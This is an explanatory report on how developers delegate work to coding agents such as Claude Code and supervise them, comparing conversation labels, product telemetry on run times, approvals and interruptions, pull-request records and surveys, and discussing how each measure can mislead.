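# How much developers delegate to coding agents and how much they supervise them: the usage data

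## What delegation and supervision look like in coding work, and what gets recorded

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, edits code, runs tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor are among the best known. Earlier coding assistants completed the line or block a person was typing, while an agent can take on a whole job, such as finding and fixing a bug, from a description in ordinary English. Delegation means giving the agent a task, or decisions within it, without directing each step. Supervision is anything a person does before, during or after the work to check, correct, approve or stop it.

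Companies that sell coding agents log how customers use them, code-hosting sites keep the changes that people and agents propose, and researchers ask developers how they delegate and supervise. The resulting figures are easy to misread. For example, a drop in recorded approvals could mean that developers have stopped paying attention, that they now check the work later, or that the product has changed what it logs as an approval.

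### From an instruction to a finished change

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it the task description and a list of available tools. When the model's reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, in some configurations after asking the user for permission. It then adds the result to the history of the exchange and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete. Each use of a tool, such as a search, a file edit or a command, is a tool call.

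Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists six typical steps for the instruction "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The user doesn't say which files to open. Someone who accepts a line completion has already decided where to work and roughly what to change, whereas someone using an agent delegates those decisions along with the typing.

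On most teams, edited code reaches the product through a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code from one branch, a separate line of work, into another. During review, collaborators read the changed lines, comment and ask for corrections. Automated tests usually run alongside. Merging makes the change part of the project. Teams can require a review before merging, but many don't, so a merged pull request doesn't prove that a second person read the code. Some agents open the pull request as well as write the code.

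### Ways of working with an agent

Developers can delegate coding work in several ways. They can write the code themselves and accept or ignore suggestions, or let an agent act but approve each edit and command first. Many let the agent run freely while they watch, and step in when it starts to go wrong. Some hand over a bug report, do other work, and don't check the agent's work until it opens a pull request.

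The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, sorts these arrangements into six levels, from autocomplete to a manager agent that hands out work to other agents and calls on a person only when something fails. Osmani describes approving consequential actions as "the default posture for most people", but describes the next level up, a bounded task with the developer nearby and able to interrupt, as the profession's centre of gravity. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and both are one practitioner's impression rather than a count. Osmani's observation that a developer normally moves between levels several times within a task is more useful, because it implies that a level describes a piece of work and rarely a person.

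Osmani also distinguishes how much a single agent does by itself from how many agents one person runs at once. Logs organised by conversation tend not to show how many agents a person is running, so a developer who watches one agent closely and a developer who glances between eight may leave similar conversations.

### The units that logs count

A session is one continuous conversation between a person and an agent. According to Anthropic, resuming yesterday's conversation in Claude Code continues the same session, while branching off a copy starts a new one. A three-day task can therefore be one session or five, depending on the developer's habits.

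Sessions consist of turns, a word that two Anthropic documents define differently. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. In *How the agent loop works*, written for programmers who build on the same software, a turn is one round trip inside the loop. That document counts a bug fix that follows from a single prompt as four turns, which the usage study would count as one. The usage study's definition is the relevant one for delegation because it measures how long the agent works between human messages.

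A permission prompt is a request for the person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Auto-approve is any setting under which the agent acts without asking. In Claude Code's manual mode, the software asks before most file edits, commands and network access. A middle setting allows file edits without asking but still asks before most commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and the person sees few prompts. Bypass mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated machines.

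Default settings affect how to interpret sessions without approval prompts. When Anthropic published its usage study in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so a session without prompts was evidence that the user had chosen to do without them. By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a widely used code editor. After that change, a session without prompts may only show that the user left the settings alone.

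An interruption is a person stopping the agent while it works. In Claude Code, the developer does this by pressing Escape, which cancels the running tool call. The developer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which picks it up within the same turn once the current tool calls finish. The developer may make the same correction either way, but only Escape stops the turn. A clarification stop is when the agent pauses to ask the person something. Settings affect this count too, because auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

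In non-interactive use, a script or a single command starts the agent, and no person takes part in the conversation. A nightly job that repairs formatting errors is one example. Anthropic offers an option for runs where nobody can answer prompts, which refuses most requests that would have needed approval and removes the agent's tool for asking questions. A log of such runs will contain no interruptions or clarification stops, whatever the quality of the work. Any supervision consists of deciding beforehand which tools the agent may use and reading the output afterward.

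### Three things "autonomy" can mean

People who say that agents are becoming more autonomous may mean that the agents run for longer, make more of the decisions, or have their results checked less often.

Running time is the easiest to measure. Anthropic uses the length of turns, which it calls "an imperfect proxy". A faster model or several helper agents working at once will shorten a turn for the same work, while more ambitious tasks lengthen it. Decisions are harder to measure because a person or program has to read the conversation and judge whether the user or the agent chose the approach. Anthropic has tried this on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Checking is the hardest to measure because much of it happens outside the logs. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent whose logs show no human may still have someone reviewing its work later in the process.

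The three can vary independently. Suppose one agent spends forty minutes updating 300 files according to a written recipe, and a colleague then reads every changed line. Another agent takes twenty seconds to pick an encryption library, install it and merge the change unread. Measured by running time, the first agent is 120 times as autonomous, but most people would worry about the second.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale of autonomy based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design choice separate from capability. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

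| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work | Either side can hand work to the other, with a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback beyond yes or no |
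| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all decisions; the user can read its activity logs | An emergency off switch |

The word "approver" can mislead, because a developer who approves every command is closer to the level 1 operator. The level 4 approver hears from the agent only occasionally.

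*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels of the scale and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The scale fits coding work less well, because Feng and colleagues rate how an agent is designed, and a Claude Code user can now cross several levels with a keystroke. The scale also covers only involvement while the agent works. A developer who ignores an agent for an hour and then rejects its pull request was an observer, or close to it, during that hour, but still decided whether to accept the work. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level by adding human help step by step until the agent passes a test. This would show how much involvement the agent needs, but usage data is needed to show how much people actually give.

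### One bug fix, four records

An invented example shows how the records differ. Customers of an online shop report that coupons are applying the discount twice. A developer opens Claude Code in the setting that allows file edits without approval but asks before running most commands. The developer's first instruction is to find the cause and fix it.

The agent searches the code, reads two files, and asks to run the tests. The developer approves and ticks the option not to be asked again about that command. Then the agent starts rewriting the coupon module, which two other teams depend on, and the developer presses Escape. So far there have been five tool calls and one interruption. In a second instruction, the developer tells the agent to leave the coupon module alone, fix the fault in the shopping cart, add a test, and open a pull request. The agent makes nine more tool calls. It undoes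 its edit, changes the cart code, reads the test file, adds a test, and runs the tests. One fails, so it corrects the cart code, runs the tests again, commits the change (saves it to the project's history), and opens the pull request. The developer approves the last two steps individually. A colleague reads the change for fifteen minutes and asks for one more test, which the developer writes by hand. The colleague approves, and the developer merges the change.

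| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation classifier | One conversation about fixing a bug, with a label for how the person and the agent worked together | The colleague's review, the hand-written test, the merge |
| Product telemetry | One session, two prompts, fourteen tool calls, three approvals by a person and eleven by settings, one commit, one pull request | Why the developer stopped the agent; everything after the pull request opened |
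| Pull-request count | One merged pull request with two commits, a review comment and an approval, perhaps marked as an agent's | Both instructions, the interruption, all three permission prompts |
| Survey | The developer's general answer about how often they use agents and check the output | This task in particular |

A classifier is a model that assigns a conversation to a category. Anthropic's scheme distinguishes directive conversations, in which the person hands over a whole task with little further exchange, from collaborative ones. The first instruction here looks directive, but the second narrows the task and overrules the agent. The whole conversation gets a single label, and which label it gets depends on how the categories are defined.

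Telemetry, the events that a product logs about its own use, needs the most careful reading, although it looks more exact. Anthropic documents what Claude Code can export to a customer's own monitoring system, including the source of each permission decision. In this case, eleven of the fourteen decisions would be marked as coming from an automatic setting. Two of those eleven are later test runs that the developer had knowingly approved in advance. Another is the edit to the coupon module, which the log would list as accepted, although the developer stopped the agent on seeing it and had the change undone. The export leaves out the text of prompts by default, so it would show the second instruction's length in characters but not its wording. In other sessions, the prompt count can also mislead, because the software logs a prompt when it starts a turn on its own.

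If the same developer did the same work in auto mode, the three human approvals would probably drop to zero, but the developer would still watch and review the work as before. If the developer also typed the correction instead of pressing Escape, the interruption would disappear and the two turns would become one longer turn. In the recorded data, the developer would appear to have stopped supervising.

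On GitHub, researchers can attribute a change to an agent only if something identifies the agent. Robbes and colleagues list the usual traces: a line in the commit that names the agent as co-author, a characteristic branch name, or a separate account for the agent. Users can turn such marks off in the settings. Without them, a pull request that an agent wrote and a human reviewed and merged looks like the developer's own work. Line completions leave no such trace, so a developer who moves from completion to an agent can appear in the data as a new user of AI.

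Only a survey could show why the developer pressed Escape or how carefully the colleague read the code, and only if it included those questions. But people answer surveys about their habits from memory. If asked whether they review code from agents before merging it, this developer would very likely say "always", although the colleague did the careful reading.

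## Classified conversations: directive and collaborative use of Claude for coding

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use its Claude models for and how much of the work they hand over. For most editions, a Claude model labels a large sample of conversations and Anthropic publishes the totals. The samples usually mix coding with other uses such as homework, recipes and business email, so a rise in delegation across a whole sample may not hold for developers.

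### How a conversation gets its label

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set up the scheme that later editions kept. They gave a Claude model each conversation and five descriptions, and asked which one best matched how the person had worked with the AI.

| Pattern | Group | What the person does | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the complete task with minimal interaction | Asks for a script that renames a folder of files |
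| Feedback loop | Automation | Goes back and forth, mainly passing on feedback from the environment | Pastes in each new error message |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Goes back and forth, refining what the AI produced | Asks for a long function to be split in two |
| Learning | Augmentation | Wants an explanation more than a finished task | Asks why a query is slow |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has the AI check the person's own work | Asks whether a hand-written query is correct |

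The two groups come from labour economics, where automation means technology substitutes for human work and augmentation means technology complements it. In the first sample, a million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2024, Handa and colleagues found 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic's later reports give 56% and 41% for the same sample, apparently because their total includes conversations that fit no pattern.

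The model's instructions affect these numbers. Each conversation gets one label, whether it is a two-line request or a day of work. If a conversation contains several patterns, the model must pick the most frequent one, and it should answer "None" liberally when the pattern is unclear. In the coupon example from the previous section, the model would have had to break a tie between directive and task iteration.

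Anthropic labels the conversations with a system called Clio, which shows what people do in aggregate without human reviewers reading individual chats. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends. For the collaboration patterns, a model answers a fixed question about each conversation, and Anthropic sees only the totals. Handa and colleagues also dropped any occupational task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Clio can also find topics that nobody listed in advance, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes the extra steps this takes. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, the system groups similar summaries and discards small groups, and another model grades what remains for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.

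The privacy rules make the labels hard to check. Anthropic could read only conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and Handa and colleagues concede that these probably differ from ordinary ones. Human raters reviewed 150 of them and agreed with the model's choice of label in 90.7% of cases, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. The direction of the errors matters more than their number, because errors that cancel out barely change the totals, but the paper doesn't break them down by pattern. All 150 conversations came from the chat product, so the check gives little idea of how well the model labels long sessions with a coding agent.

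### The April 2025 software study

*AI's impact on software development* (Anthropic, 2025), an edition that covers only coding, applied the five labels to 500,000 coding interactions from April 6 to 13, 2025. Half of the initial sample came from Claude Code, which was new at the time. The other half came from Claude.ai, where a model picked out the conversations about coding. The study excluded business plans (Team and Enterprise) and customers who connect their own software to Claude.

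Anthropic classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, which includes directive conversations and feedback loops, compared with 49% on Claude.ai. Directive conversations made up 43.8% of all classified conversations on Claude Code and 27.5% on Claude.ai, while feedback loops made up 35.8% on Claude Code and 21.3% on Claude.ai.

Fewer than half of the Claude Code conversations were complete handovers. Automation was about 31 percentage points higher on Claude Code than on Claude.ai, but nearly half of that gap (14.5 points) came from feedback loops, in which the person kept coming back.

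Anthropic suggested that automation would increase as agents spread. The comparison is weak support for that, because it doesn't track the same people across both products. Anthropic acknowledged that early users of Claude Code were probably more experienced or adventurous than most developers. They may also have used the agent for jobs they wanted to hand over and the chat window for questions.

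### Why pasting an error message counts as automation

Suppose a developer asks Claude for a data-analysis script, runs it, and pastes the resulting error into the chat. Claude corrects the script, the developer pastes in the next error, and after five rounds the script works. Anthropic's scheme classifies this as automation because the developer only relayed error messages and contributed no ideas about the code. If the developer had asked for a different chart or a simpler structure, a conversation of the same length would have counted as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

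This division is reasonable for an economist who wants to know who did the programming, since the AI found the faults and wrote the fixes while the person relayed messages. It measures supervision much less well, because the developer ran the code after every attempt, saw whether it worked, and could have given up or changed course at any point. Anthropic acknowledged much the same in the April study, writing that the pattern "differs qualitatively from traditional automation" because it still needs the user's supervision and input.

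Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of feedback loops, which count as automation, concerned coding and debugging. Within Claude.ai, Anthropic found that feedback loops were 18.3 percentage points more common in software conversations than in others, while directive conversations were 11.2 points less common. Coding on Claude.ai therefore counted as more automated than other uses, even though people handed over whole tasks less often.

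How feedback loops are classified can also reverse or exaggerate the result for a single task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on the theory of AI automation, reuses Anthropic's labels and marks each occupational task as automated or augmented, whichever share is larger. It lists one task as augmented by 48.23% to 47.87%. Feedback loops make up 24.47 points of the automated share. If they counted as collaboration, the split would be about 73% to 23%, and the task would look like one that people usually work on with Claude rather than hand over outright.

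Anthropic's descriptions of the feedback loop category have also changed. Its June 2026 report gives the example of a person who asks for an edited email and then tells Claude to make it more casual. Under the original instructions, that would be task iteration, because the person is refining the output and not passing on anything from the environment. The report's example isn't the instruction the classifier receives, so the labels may not have changed, but it shows how small the difference between the two categories is.

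Agents make the distinction even less clear. An agent that can run the script will read the error itself and try again, so the five rounds become one request. The conversation's label changes from feedback loop to directive, and the automation total stays the same. The developer no longer relays error messages but may read the finished script just as carefully as before.

The April study found more feedback loops on Claude Code than in chat, although one would expect fewer given this pattern. Anthropic didn't explain why. Developers may have brought harder bugs to the agent, or reported faults that only showed up once the application was running. The classifier may also have counted test output that the agent had fetched as feedback from the developer.

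### Directive use after April 2025

The later editions again cover all kinds of use and add the first-party API, through which customers' own programs send requests directly to Anthropic. The table lists the April coding figures with the others because the two sets are easy to confuse. Directive use was 27% for all uses of Claude.ai in the first sample and 27.5% for coding on Claude.ai four months later.

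| Data from | Product | Covers | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude.ai | All use | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Claude.ai | Coding only | 27.5% | 49% | Not given |
| April 2025 | Claude Code | Coding only | 43.8% | 79% | 21% |
| August 2025 | Claude.ai | All use | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| August 2025 | API | All use | Not given | 77% | Not given |
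| November 2025 | Claude.ai | All use | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| November 2025 | API | All use | 64% | About 75% | Not given |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | All use | Not given | Not given | 53% |

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, published in September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) reported that directive use had jumped from 27% to 39% and that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. They suggested that better models needed fewer corrections or that users had grown more confident about delegating, and added that the user base might have changed. In *Economic primitives*, published in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that directive use had dropped seven percentage points in three months and that augmentation was ahead again. It concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but that the August figure of 39% had overstated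 its speed.

Each sample contains about a million conversations, so random error is negligible and the differences between these weeks must have another cause. The classifier may be one. Anthropic labelled the August data with a newer Claude model than it had used for the previous edition. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August data with the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly, and because it rose across many occupational categories, they ruled out a change in the mix of tasks as the cause. But the four-point difference between the two classifiers is half of the rise in automation since the first sample, and would probably have been enough to keep augmentation ahead in August. It is also as large as the fall in automation from August to November, when Anthropic changed the classifier again. Whether automation or augmentation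 is ahead in a given month therefore means very little. The twelve-point rise and seven-point fall in directive use are harder to attribute to the classifier alone.

Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that persists between chats, may have caused the November reversal by encouraging people to work alongside Claude, but it didn't test this. The reversal doesn't fit well with students returning from school holidays, which fall in August in many countries. One would expect students to ask for explanations, but most of the increase in collaborative use came from people refining outputs, and less came from people asking for explanations. Some directive use may not come from ordinary users. Appel and colleagues noticed unusually high directive use in Utah and traced a notable part of the state's traffic to possible coordinated abuse, although their checks suggested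 that it wasn't driving the results.

The September report found that tasks creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude.ai conversations between the first sample and August, while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues took this as a sign that models had become more reliable, so people spent less time on repairs. If so, feedback loops in coding should have become less common too. But the categories are too loose to give that argument much support. Most of the increase in creation comes from a single task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which also covers work on existing code. Of two nearly identical tasks for correcting errors in software, one rose from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. And in November, modifying software to correct errors was still the most common task on Claude.ai.

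For the next edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of February 2026 and found that augmentation on Claude.ai had edged up again, to 53% according to the trade publication PPC Land. People who had signed up at least six months earlier refined outputs more often than newer users and gave directive instructions less often. Anthropic wrote that this was evidence against its earlier guess that automated use would be typical of experienced, sophisticated users. However, the data cover all use of Claude.ai, not just coding, and an experienced user who refines a document in chat may hand over whole features in Claude Code.

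In its June 2026 report, Anthropic no longer treats the split between automation and augmentation as a headline measure and uses it only to compare groups of survey respondents. Anthropic's public dashboard for the Index lists its last update as June 26, 2026.

### Coding moves out of the chat window

Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Anthropic reports that their share shrank by 18% on Claude.ai and grew by 14% on the API between August 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic notes that by February, Claude Code data made up a large part of the API sample.

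A developer who used to debug in the chat window and now uses Claude Code drops out of the Claude.ai figures. That developer may be delegating far more than before, while the remaining conversations on Claude.ai look slightly more collaborative. The direct effect on the average is small. In April 2025, software conversations on Claude.ai were about seven percentage points more automated than others, so the three-point fall in coding's share between August and November would have lowered the automation share by only around 0.2 points, but it fell by four. Directive use should have risen slightly, because coding conversations were less directive than the rest. Unless the developers who left delegated unusually heavily, their departure doesn't explain the November reversal. More importantly, the longest series in the Index now covers a shrinking part of coding and misses much of the coding people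 do with agents.

The API figures can't fill the gap. The classifier reads a whole conversation on Claude.ai, but each API record is only one prompt and one response, and Anthropic has no information linking it to earlier exchanges. A request from the middle of a long collaboration can therefore look as if the user delegated the whole task. For this reason, the 64% directive share in November likely overstates how often people delegate whole tasks, by an unknown amount. Many API requests also come from programs, such as a company's system for sorting email, with no person there to collaborate.

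Claude Code makes the API records even harder to interpret. Its agent loop breaks a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels them as separate tasks. The coupon fix from the previous section would count as one conversation in the April 2025 study but as about fifteen records in an API sample. A developer with long sessions therefore gets more weight than one with short sessions, and no single record shows how the developer behaved overall.

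This may be why automation on the API "decreased sharply" in February 2026, just as Claude Code made up more of the traffic. The drop would otherwise be odd, since Anthropic had earlier classified 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation. PPC Land attributes it to a shift in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, because a fragment of an agent's work may not look like a person handing over a task, but Anthropic's main text doesn't give a reason. The decrease shouldn't be taken as evidence that developers took work back from their agents.

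In its June 2026 report, Anthropic conceded that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and it relied more on a measure of autonomy, for which a model rates from 1 to 5 how much decision-making the person left to Claude. Autonomy differs from automation. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which hands over the whole task but leaves the AI little to decide. The two measures ranked API and Claude.ai use in opposite order in November 2025, when API requests were twice as likely as Claude.ai conversations to be directive, but Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average.

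Across all uses, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on this scale than conversations in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product for long-running tasks. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. For scripts and code snippets, the closest available measure of coding, the gap was 0.53 points. The gap narrowed to 0.26 when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range Sonnet models.

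The clearest example comes from writing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Some of those sessions may have been run by scripts. Even so, this is better evidence than the Claude.ai series that the move to agents goes along with more delegation, because it compares similar work. But it still compares different people, who chose their tool, and it isn't clear what a half-point difference on a model's five-point scale means in hours or decisions.

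### What happens outside the label

Handa and colleagues couldn't observe whether users copied code into their own projects, checked it against other sources or only took ideas from it. They suggested that the true share of augmentation might be higher than they measured, since people may rework an answer after leaving the chat. The April 2025 study has the same limit. It covers what developers delegated, but not how they used the code or how good it was.

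None of the five patterns records a person checking the AI's work. In "validation", the AI checks the person's work. This was the smallest category in the first sample, and nearly all of it concerned translation between languages. The labels depend on what people type, and people often read carefully without typing anything. A developer who hands over a task and requests no corrections leaves a directive conversation, whether they read every changed line or never looked. Someone who glances at the result and asks for another version three times will probably count as a collaborator. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, captures the division of work more closely by examining who made which decisions, but it too is limited to what happened in the session.

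The reports also don't follow individual users over time. They sample conversations, and each edition up to March 2026 used separate samples of roughly a week. Appel and colleagues note that, in past work, sampling by user gave similar results. This suggests that a few heavy users don't dominate the averages, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their habits. *Learning curves* compares new and experienced users, but only within one week, and it misses people who had tried Claude and given up. For a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked up to 20 sessions to each respondent, across chat, Cowork and Claude Code, but all of them came from a few weeks in May and June. Linking sessions in this way for a year could show whether developers who move from chat to an agent start to delegate more or were already doing so.

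## Product telemetry: run time, approvals and interruptions

Claude Code's logs show how long the agent worked, which actions a person approved and when somebody pressed Escape, none of which a label such as "directive" captures. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, combines those logs with a sample of tool calls from the company's public API. Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, but on the API, which covers the agents of thousands of customers, it sees only one tool call at a time. It used a Claude model for figures that required judgement, such as how complex a task was or why someone interrupted. It validated these judgements against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading customers' conversations.

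### How long the agent runs

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. Only the very longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Someone who runs 20 turns each working day would see a turn that long about once every ten weeks.

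Anthropic focuses on these extreme turns because they come from the most ambitious uses and may show where autonomy is heading. That is reasonable for a forecast, but the near doubling doesn't describe an ordinary working day well. The steady median doesn't prove that habits stayed the same, either. Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and new users give the agent less freedom, so their short turns could have offset longer turns from established users.

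The same composition effect could explain the decline in January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers doubled the number of turns and none of their turns ran long, the top 0.1% of the new total would be the top 0.2% of the old one. The 99.9th percentile would then drop to the old 99.8th, even if established users changed nothing. Anthropic suggests this explanation and a second one, that people returned from the holidays and swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a newsletter commentary, adds that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model.

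### A vendor's figures for the same product

*AI Agent Autonomy* is by Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Jellyfish combined its customers' Claude Code telemetry with their GitHub activity. It found a median run time of one minute and a 99th percentile of 27 minutes. The 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure.

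The two sets of numbers are less comparable than they look. Jellyfish measures turns in whole minutes and adds one, so its median of one minute is the lowest value the method can produce. At the long end, Jellyfish hasn't separated runs started by scripts from sessions with a person present, whereas Anthropic counted only interactive sessions. Jellyfish's longest turns also include a lot of waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because an automated build-and-test process hadn't finished, and another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Anthropic also measures elapsed time, so some of its 45-minute turns may be mostly waiting too.

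Jellyfish also scored supervision, which it defines as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person is active, and counted 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and 83% of those above the 99.9th. Much of this difference arises because the score is a share of the turn's length. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one, so long turns would score low even if every developer behaved identically. The measure also seems to depend on typing, so someone who reads along closely without typing would count as inactive. Jellyfish's telemetry also can't distinguish interrupting a run from giving the agent more context.

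Jellyfish's claim that long-running agents are more productive has a related problem. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits, about 20 times as many as turns below the 90th percentile. But each of those turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while most of the others lasted a minute or two, so the long turns probably produced fewer commits per minute. Long turns may still help a developer who spends that time on something else, but that is a different claim from Jellyfish's.

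### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic infers from its run times that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The 99.9th percentile of run time rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release. Anthropic takes this as a sign that run time depends on more than model capability, with other factors such as heavy users learning to trust the tool, people attempting more ambitious tasks and the product itself improving. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide further evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

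The smooth climb is weak evidence for Anthropic's view. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users switch to a new model at their own pace, so a sudden jump in ability could easily look like a gradual rise. Jellyfish's data help a little because they separate the models. Under Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of run time stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. Under its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. Jellyfish concludes that new models lengthen runs, but the return to the old range fits Anthropic's view better, since it suggests that something other than the model was limiting how long agents ran.

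The staff figures alone don't show an overhang. Better models need less help, so success can rise and interventions fall while people give agents exactly as much freedom as the agents can handle. Shorter sessions would also lower the number of interventions per session. "Intervention" presumably covers more than interruptions, because at the highest interruption rate Anthropic reports for customers, 9% of turns, a session would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions. A proper test would give agents more freedom on the same tasks and check whether the results held up.

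Anthropic also compared its run times with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 42-minute turn that Anthropic used, its 99.9th percentile, seems to leave most of the models' ability unused. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were also getting harder to measure.

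But a time horizon, as METR explains, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as the expert would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. At that speed, Claude Code's longest turns would already have been at the limit of what METR measured, leaving no overhang to explain. METR's test conditions also differ from developers' everyday work. Its agents get self-contained tasks that a program can grade, with no person involved and nothing at stake. The time horizon is the task length at which they fail half the time, and few developers would routinely hand over work with those odds.

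Anthropic recognises most of this. It rightly says in a footnote to its study that it is not trying to reason across the two metrics, but it does so in the main text when it concludes that "together they suggest" that agents' freedom in practice lags behind their ability. Jellyfish makes the same mistake more openly when it predicts from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

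### Approvals and interruptions among experienced users

Run time doesn't show whether anyone was watching the agent, so Anthropic also measured how often people used full auto-approve and how often they interrupted. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

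Anthropic thinks the way people supervise agents changes with experience. Beginners check each action before it happens and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If experience simply made people careless, the interruption rate would probably fall.

It helps to convert the rates into something easier to picture. Take a session of four turns and assume that each turn is independent of the others. The chance of at least one interruption is one minus the chance that all four turns run undisturbed:

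- For a new user, 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.
- For an experienced user, 1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 31%.

In practice, interruptions probably cluster, because users interrupt several times when a session is going badly. If so, fewer sessions contain an interruption than these figures suggest. Even experienced users would complete most sessions of this length without stopping the agent.

A rate per turn also doesn't measure how often people step in per hour, which depends on how long the turns are. The rows below use invented turn lengths, starting at 45 seconds.

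| User | Length of each turn | Turns per hour of agent work | Share interrupted | Interruptions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 45 seconds | 80 | 5% | 4.0 |
| Experienced | 45 seconds | 80 | 9% | 7.2 |
| Experienced | 81 seconds | 44 | 9% | 4.0 |
| Experienced | 3 minutes | 20 | 9% | 1.8 |

If experienced users' turns are 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, both groups interrupt equally often per hour of agent work. If their turns are even longer, experienced users interrupt less often per hour, despite interrupting more often per turn. People who auto-approve more very likely have longer turns too. Without turn lengths broken down by experience, the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show whether experienced users supervise a given amount of work more or less than beginners do.

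### Other explanations for the rise in interruptions

Experienced users may interrupt more often because they attempt harder work, even if they watch no more carefully than new users. Anthropic found that interruptions become more frequent as tasks get more complex, and it concedes that harder tasks would need more human input. Comparing new and experienced users on equally complex tasks would show how much of the increase is not explained by complexity.

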